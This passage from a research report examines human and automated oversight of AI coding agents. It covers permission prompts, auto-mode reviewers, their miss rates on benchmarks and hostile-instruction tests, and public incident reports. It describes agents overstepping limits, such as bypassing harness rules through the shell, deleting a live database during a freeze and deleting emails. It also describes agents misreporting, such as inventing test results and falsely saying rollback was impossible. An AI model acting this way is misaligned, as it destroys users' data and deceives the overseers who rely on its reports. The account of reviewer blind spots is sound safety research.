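Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' agents. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. We can't tell from the published averages how many of these a person had approved.

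### Prompts, plans and standing rules

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It later reported that the rate had reached 97% by August 2026. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't establish that people miss dangerous commands. In the database example, two changes in every 1,000 are harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 of the 1,000, and those 30 may include both harmful changes or neither. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence that people miss dangerous commands.

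Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, 13 times the rate for single prompts. This difference may reflect timing rather than more careful review of batches. A plan comes early in a task, when the agent is still guessing what the user wants, so a user may reject it because it picks the wrong software library. Most such choices have been made by the time a command appears.

Interviews with programmers support this more ordinary explanation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), the 17 experienced developers described planning as a negotiation in which they questioned the agent and asked for revisions. Someone who always rejects the first draft of a plan and accepts the second has a rejection rate of 50%, even if no draft contains anything dangerous.

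The 39% figure is evidence that people engage with plans enough to want changes, but not that they would notice a harmful step or that the agent will follow the plan they accept. Several of the developers still treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what happened in between. Reviewing a plan carefully offers little protection unless something makes the agent follow it.

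Many users had turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

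Some of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Depending on which is meant, between a quarter and a half of all users had given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell, and many of them may have believed that it still asked before doing anything important.

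### Why people keep clicking "allow"

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 software practitioners how they handle permission requests and surveyed 115 more. About 48% of those asked said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews help explain why. One person had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, would read nothing and just test the result. In addition, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. Users can therefore click "allow" out of trust, boredom or time pressure, and it's impossible to tell which from the log.

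Salerno and colleagues warn against permission systems that treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. The same warning applies when gathering evidence for more delegation. A company that requires 30,000 clean changes before it removes a permission prompt can't simply count 30,000 approved ones, because people can click to approve a change that is incorrect.

Refusals are also ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set by refusing. For example, if a user refuses a command that reads a password file, the harness may block that command while the agent looks for the password elsewhere.

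Prompts are only part of how programmers supervise agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight, none of which is action-by-action approval. The table matches each form with the nearest grade of delegation and the closest figures from Salerno and colleagues' survey, where respondents could choose several answers.

| Form of oversight | Nearest grade | Share of survey respondents |
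|---|---|---|
| A priori control: setting limits and instructions before a task | Batched approval through standing rules, if the harness enforces them | 50.5% set limits in advance |
| Co-planning: drafting and revising a plan with the agent | Batched approval of a plan | No comparable figure |
| Real-time monitoring: watching the agent and stepping in | Supervisory veto | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent |
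| Post hoc review: checking the finished work | Full delegation, checked afterwards | 52.3% check the result at the end |

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely monitored agents in real time, which seems to conflict with the survey's 69.2%. But their interviews took place in mid-2025, a year before the survey, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished before there was much to watch. The survey also asked what people do but not how often they do it. Even experienced users interrupt agents in only 9% of turns, so it is quite possible that most people step in sometimes and few do so regularly.

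When the developers did step in, it often didn't help. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The developers also tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, when the agent might already have done the damage.

Most users relied on checking finished work, and they took shortcuts there too. They treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, although code with hidden defects had passed the supplied tests in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. They also skimmed summaries and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

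Both studies rely on self-reports. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, and the four forms partly reflect interview questions about what people did before, during and after a task. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

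### Serious harm in flagged sessions

One set of records does cover harm. In May and June 2026, Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

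Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. The ranking reverses whenever auto-mode sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so outsiders can't rule out a reversal or calculate a margin of error.

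Users also chose which mode to work in. Auto mode was still an optional preview, released in March and made generally available in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Some users may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. One engineer in Vorwerck's customer stories uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every action by hand on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes. A severity of 7 means harm to production systems, so this habit could produce more serious harm in the manual group even if both kinds of review were equally good.

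Vorwerck says the agent runs nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the old default. This probably puts auto mode at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the agent has more opportunities to do harm in each session. Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for session length, type of task or model version.

The manual group is also mixed, because about half of command-line users had standing rules. A harmful command in a "manually approved" session may therefore have run without a prompt. The comparison is between auto mode and prompts as people use them in practice, which can help a vendor choose a default but doesn't show what an attentive reviewer could achieve.

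Grading by a model may also make auto mode look safer than it was. Random mistakes made equally often in both groups would usually narrow the gap between them, but the grader may miss more harm in the auto mode group. Auto mode lets an action through when a model classifies it as acceptable. If that model is wrong, the grader may repeat the mistake and record no harm. A person's careless approval is easier for the grader to spot.

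Given these uncertainties, the comparison is modest evidence that auto mode didn't greatly increase serious harm among the people who chose it. The result is in the same direction as the tester experiment's, but it isn't strong enough to conclude that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### New defaults, and the exceptions users make

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except where users had chosen a different setting. Enterprise customers and those using cloud platforms still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. The Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code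 editor.

As a result, users who never open the settings no longer approve actions themselves; a model does it for them. This matters because most new users had left prompts on, and the logs will now reflect the vendor's choice of grade more than the user's.

Cursor has made a similar change for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that lists of permitted commands and a sandbox handle most actions, and an automated reviewer judges the rest. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. When an action is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and often finds another way, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

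Gomes and McPeak contrast this 4% with the roughly 40% of actions that had previously been blocked for some enterprise customers. The two percentages aren't comparable, since the 4% leaves out everything that never reached the reviewer. They also don't measure safety, because a reviewer that blocked nothing would interrupt even fewer chats. The payroll software company Gusto found that auto mode denied at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but a count of denials doesn't show how many were justified or what the reviewer missed.

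Even enthusiastic customers still approve some actions themselves. The Nuro engineer who left an agent running overnight reviews its comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic selected these stories for marketing, but it had little reason to invent the exceptions. Like the engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand, these users keep control of approval where a mistake would be hard to undo or affect other people.

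### A system that kept approval

PegasusAI Studio is a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings for these agents. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation, but the developers have not moved any class of action to that setting.

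By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where it could alter the settings that control its permissions. It must also ask before submitting any computation to the cluster, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

In at least one case, an agent made a quick repair even with a user approving it. A computation that reconstructs images of a black hole failed twice because three of its software packages were missing. The agent found the cause and rebuilt the packages with the user's approval. The next run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure.

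Thareja and colleagues' principle is "Autonomy must follow evidence". For example, they want evidence that the agent can reliably resubmit a repaired computation without human correction before they let it do so on its own. After a failed run, the system records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they reran the computation and how that run ended. It then asks whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem.

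The developers had no feedback to analyse when they wrote, and the users so far have mostly been themselves and their collaborators. The question they plan to ask users also measures success more than safety. If an agent got a computation running by deleting old results to free space, the user might report that the suggestion worked and discover the loss weeks later. The developers would need to ask about side effects too. They also offer no comparable evidence for the project edits that already run without approval.

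### What observation can establish about safety

Usage records can show how often people refuse a permission prompt, how quickly standing rules accumulate and which actions people still insist on approving. They can also prove that a kind of harm happens, because a single case, such as a deleted production database, is enough. To estimate how often it happens, somebody has to examine a random sample of all sessions, including those that no safety system flagged. Even then, some harm leaves no trace in the session, as when an agent exposes a password that a thief uses a month later.

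Comparing two grades requires similar people doing similar work under each, so a change of default allows a better comparison than users' own choices do. A vendor could switch randomly chosen accounts a month before the others, then compare serious harm across all sessions in both groups. Anthropic published its comparison of flagged sessions a week before the August switch, so that comparison couldn't use the change this way. A vendor could also insert fake dangerous commands into real work, as the tester study did in an artificial setting, and measure how often users catch them. Users would have to agree to this beforehand, and knowing might make them more careful.

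Serious harm is rare, so such comparisons need many sessions. If it occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions under one grade and 1 in 20,000 under another, each group needs about 470,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large vendor could manage this, since Anthropic drew on 500,000 sessions for one part of its February study. A company with 50 programmers, each starting five sessions every working day, would need about 15 years.

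## Tests of models that approve actions in a person's place

Vendors can tell from their logs how rarely automated reviewers interrupt people, but not how many harmful actions the reviewers let through. To measure that, testers collect actions that a reviewer should stop and count how many it allows. Vendors and outside researchers did this in 2026, and the miss rates they reported for Claude Code's auto mode range from about 6% to 81%. The rates differ more because the tests used different actions, and different people decided what counted as unauthorised, than because the reviewer changed.

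### What auto mode checks

In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search code, run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because users can inspect and reverse them with version control. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and requests to start another agent.

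The user's standing rules still apply, so if a rule allows a code formatter, the formatter runs without review. However, auto mode ignores rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the reviewer.

The reviewer is a language model with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as leaking data, switching off logs or changing other people's work. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and "Can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission. The harness gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the tools' outputs, so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the reviewer. Without those outputs, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number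 in a list or made it up.

A fast check first gives only a yes or no, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. If it flags the action, a slower check reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding.

When the harness blocks an action, it normally tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. If the agent is running in a script with nobody to ask, the harness ends the session instead.

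OpenAI's Codex sends an action to a reviewer model only if the action would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three.

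### False positives and misses

A false positive is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a miss is a harmful one that it allows. Anthropic measured both in March, using real actions by its employees' agents and synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it overreaches while trying to help.

| Arrangement | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
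|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only overturn the fast check's blocks, so it never catches anything the fast check missed. It releases most of the harmless actions that were blocked and some of the harmful ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the possible loss. Suppose the same rates held for the 1,000 weekly changes in the database example, and each false positive wasted $10 of work. The slower check would avoid about 81 false positives, saving $810, but let through an extra $1,040 of harm. The company would do slightly better with the fast check alone. If backups recovered 90% of each loss, the extra harm would fall to $104, and the slower check would easily be worth it.

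The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%, or $800 to $3,000 of harm a week in the database example. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the fast check and compare designs, and reviewers tend to do better on cases used to develop them than on new ones. Both the selection and the tuning are reasons to suspect that the true rate was above 17%.

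Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved and caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of overreach. It caught 99.3% of attacks by hostile instructions when only three kinds of attack were counted, but 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious, but they don't give the number of cases.

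### Recognising danger, misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The reviewer accepted the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

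A force-push is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognise one from examples. But the model has to judge whether the user wanted it from a few words, which may not be enough to tell. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

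*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this weak point. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which a user asks an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In some tasks the user names a single target, while in others the user only says that something "could use attention". An answer key lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone, such as a colleague's job with a very similar name.

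Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. By the answer key, 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). Of the 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder. Auto mode never sends such edits to the reviewer, on the grounds that they are easy to reverse, but some files in the test recorded the live state of the system, so editing them could do real damage.

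The reviewer judged the other 160 actions. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%), so on these tasks a block did not indicate that the agent had exceeded its permission. Agents completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure with Anthropic's 17%. Their stress test, AmPermBench, puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which somebody had already noticed a problem. A different model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions, but a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, so labelling errors can't explain much of the gap.

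The answer key may explain more of it. Some requests ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my", but the key permits cancelling only the user's own jobs. Ji and colleagues nevertheless describe the key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents attempted 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of these broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the tools' output.

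A reviewer can't enforce a limit it was never given, so the 81% figure shows the risk of vague requests but is a poor measure of how well auto mode applies limits it knows about. Asking the user has an advantage here, because the user knows whose jobs they meant even if they didn't say so.

### Stating what the agent may touch

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request. One revised request, for example, allowed the agent to delete only development files that belonged to a user called Alex and to the login component. The products' reviewers judged the same recorded actions again.

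| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both misses and false positives, whereas a stricter threshold would have reduced misses but increased false positives. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each judged its own agent's actions and the verdicts varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

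Stronger models didn't help when the limits were missing. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the slower check, and the harness treats a missing verdict as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code blocked 134 with the stronger model, up from 23 with the weaker one. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models judged both risk and intent better. That may well be true when the request contains enough information to judge.

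More information about the targets didn't help by itself either. Across ten model settings, reviewers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions under the original requests and 59% when they also received the tools' output and details such as each target's owner. Once the limits were stated, the same information cut misses from 9% to 1%. A reviewer can apply a rule about ownership only if it can find out who owns the target, so Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output makes such rules harder to apply. By August, Anthropic had begun giving the reviewer selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

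Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. In the original runs, 91 of 384 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated all 384 tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action.

Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own, and most of Yan's participants avoided committing themselves when given the chance to write standing rules. A company could set some limits once for everyone, such as a ban on touching other teams' resources. Nobody has tested what happens when the limits are incomplete or wrong.

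Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar effect with rules about kinds of action, such as "permanently deletes data". Adding examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules raised the catch rate of all 23 models tested. For the best-studied model, the catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of check, and language models wrote the test cases. Part of the gain comes from the examples giving the models boundaries that the labellers had used but the short rules had left out.

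Even clear limits don't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that runs each command in a sandbox, gives the reviewer a short report of its effects, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer blocks it. In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran destructive code, the method reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. It blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the code was safe. The version of auto mode in this comparison used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so its score doesn't describe Anthropic's product. The method can't undo effects outside the sandbox, so the sandbox has no network access.

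### Whether a block reflects a judgement

Some benchmarks present the same action with valid and invalid permission, so that a reviewer can't score well by blocking everything. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a refund might be permitted under an active delegation and forbidden after someone withdraws that delegation. Two of the eight reviewers made no errors on the 160 test cases. Another, which looks for harmful content instead of checking permission, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

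In one run, a small model and its test harness stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but the harness blocked 58 of those by default because it could not read the model's answers. They also stopped 70 of the 80 lawful actions. After Jing and colleagues fixed the answer format, the model still stopped every forbidden action and allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. One model reviewed 1,215 requests from public access-control examples and wrongly approved only one. A second reviewer added after it corrected that error but also refused 171 lawful requests.

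*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to judge for themselves whether they had permission, with no separate reviewer. Each test paired two settings for the same request, and an agent passed only if it carried out the request in one and refused it in the other, where the user or the source lacked authority. The agents passed 5.8% of pairs without information about authority and 49% with it. They still failed to carry out 37% of authorised requests, often because the data seemed sensitive. A reviewer can't fix those failures, because it can only stop actions the agent tries to take.

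### Results under attack

Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its reviewer model by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld other attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are better evidence because Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer to them. Among these, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12% of the withheld attacks at first, it would now miss about 8%.

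Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested hostile instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But repeats of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%.

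This result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without one. The test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer, a reduction of about 70%, although the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and published it shortly after OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer.

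Trębacz and colleagues report cases from their own tests in which someone could mislead the reviewer, and say that nobody should treat it as a guarantee. They also do not claim that it protects against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

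An agent rarely proposes an action that looks wrong to it. If the reviewer reasons the same way, it will approve the very actions it is there to stop. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both err as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each errs 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the reviewer misses 37% of the agent's errors, instead of the 10% it would miss if their errors were independent.

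One source of correlation is easy to remove. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate an action as safer when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when it is presented in a new conversation. In one test, presenting a code change as the model's own earlier turn made the model five times as likely to approve it, even though the change followed hostile instructions. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The reviewer should judge the action in a fresh context, which both auto mode and Codex provide. The bias was weak or absent when models judged examples from other sources, so a test on a fixed set of examples can make self-review look safer than it is.

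A reviewer that runs the same model as the agent has the same knowledge, even when it starts with a fresh context. In an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of the same model failed 39% and 37% of their missions. Both copies failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did, compared with about 24% if their failures had been independent.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps little, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models on true and false claims, reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors (0.26 against 0.36), but both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second way of reading the judgements showed no benefit from mixing families. Judging a claim is simpler than judging an agent's action, but the formula applies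 to both, so a buyer has reason to care more about a reviewer's accuracy than about who made it. Adding more reviewers of the same kind also soon stops helping. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates that any number of reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is worth at most two independent opinions.

### Evidence for replacing a person

The most useful figure is the reviewer's miss rate on harmful actions that the agent really attempted, because it includes any mistakes the reviewer and the agent share. Tests with planted commands or synthetic attacks leave those mistakes out. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, 11% of the commands planted in the tester study and 5.7% of synthetic leaks. Shared mistakes would produce this order, but the three sets also contain different kinds of action, which could affect the rates.

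Real harmful actions are slow to collect. Estimating a 17% miss rate to within three percentage points takes about 600 of them. If 2 in 1,000 of an agent's actions are harmful, it has to take 300,000 actions to produce that many, and somebody has to find them. The misses are the hardest to find because they are mixed in with the actions the reviewer allowed, at a rate of about 1 in 3,000.

The count should include actions that skip review. Otherwise it will omit failures like the 51 file edits in AmPermBench. It should separate refusals from missing verdicts, and be reported alongside the false positive rate and the rules used to decide what was authorised.

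The reviewer has to do better than the person it replaces. This is easier when that person is a programmer who keeps clicking through prompts, since even a reviewer that missed 30% of harmful actions would do better than testers who missed 86%. It is unknown whether a reviewer would do better than someone who approves a few consequential actions a day and knows limits that they never wrote down, because neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues had people judge the same actions.

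Results also go out of date. Auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Claude Sonnet 5 in Yang and colleagues' test in November, so the 17% was measured on a reviewer that users no longer have. Because auto mode is now the default, many users will get the next reviewer without choosing it. A company that keeps a record of harmful and wrongly blocked actions can test each new reviewer on them without carrying them out, as Yang and colleagues did.

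## Incident reports and tests of rollback

Every reviewer, human or automated, lets some harmful actions through. The loss then depends on how soon somebody notices and how much they can still restore. Public incident reports are the most direct evidence on both because they describe actual harm, but they can't show how often such harm happens.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub pages where programmers report bugs, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then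 checked its work.

Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown to do damage. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them, and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%.

Agents rarely noticed what they had done. In the reports that include the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. People noticed at once in 83% of the cases with enough detail to tell, and later in 10%. In 8%, the affected user never noticed, typically because an attack had silently copied a password.

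Of the cases whose recoverability the researchers could judge, 40% were unrecoverable, either completely (23%) or in part (17%). Another 29% took a lot of effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to repair.

The researchers trace the causes to the model, the harness and the user, and many reports involve more than one of these. The model was a cause in 168 reports. Usually it did something the user hadn't intended. For example, an agent that was asked to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. In 56 reports the model didn't follow an explicit instruction.

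The harness contributed to 218 incidents. In 77 of these, the agent used a shell command to get around a limit that covered only the harness's built-in tools. For example, if the built-in file reader blocks a file, the agent can often print it from the shell. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. Blocking the usual delete command, for instance, doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. Rigid rules also led users to turn off protection, which resulted in damage. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

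Users contributed to the incidents in 105 reports. In 80 of those, or 28% of all the reports, they did so by letting the agent act without prompts. About a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions also started with permission checks off. These similar shares don't show that turning prompts off makes no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported under either setting.

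A collection of incident reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Gemini for 32, but that may only be because Claude Code has more users or its users file more bug reports. The percentages within the collection are also skewed. If people report one in ten losses that they can't recover from, but only one in a hundred that they can, then a collection in which 40% of cases are unrecoverable implies a true share of about 6%. The detection figures probably understate the problem, since people can't report harm that they never discover.

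I would therefore use the 290 reports as a list of ways to fail, not as an estimate of r, the share of a loss that rollback recovers. Individual cases are more useful for finding out which grade of delegation was actually in force when something went wrong.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

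Lemkin had asked for per-action approval, but the harness let the agent run a destructive command during the freeze, so for that command the agent had full delegation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separation is the strongest protection of the three, because an agent can't delete a live database it can't reach.

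The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin writes that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Vanlightly, a software engineer, also writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and performed the rollback. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, had already explained that rollback covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could restore.

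According to the guide, rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. That may be acceptable in a trial project, but in a busy shop, restoring yesterday's database would also erase today's orders.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 messages, according to TechBriefly (2026). The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

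Yue reported that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. When a session grows too long for the model to read all at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the summary can omit an instruction. The same thing happened in 28 of the 290 reports. A model that was better at following instructions wouldn't help, because the instruction is no longer in the text it reads.

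The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. The user's real inbox was larger, so the test may never have produced a session long enough to trigger compaction. If so, those weeks of good behaviour were no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction.

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She thought she had per-action approval, and when that failed she tried to use a veto, which failed too. Yan cites the case as an example of an instruction that isn't an enforced limit. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been an enforced limit. A veto requires a stop control in the harness that works even if the model ignores every message.

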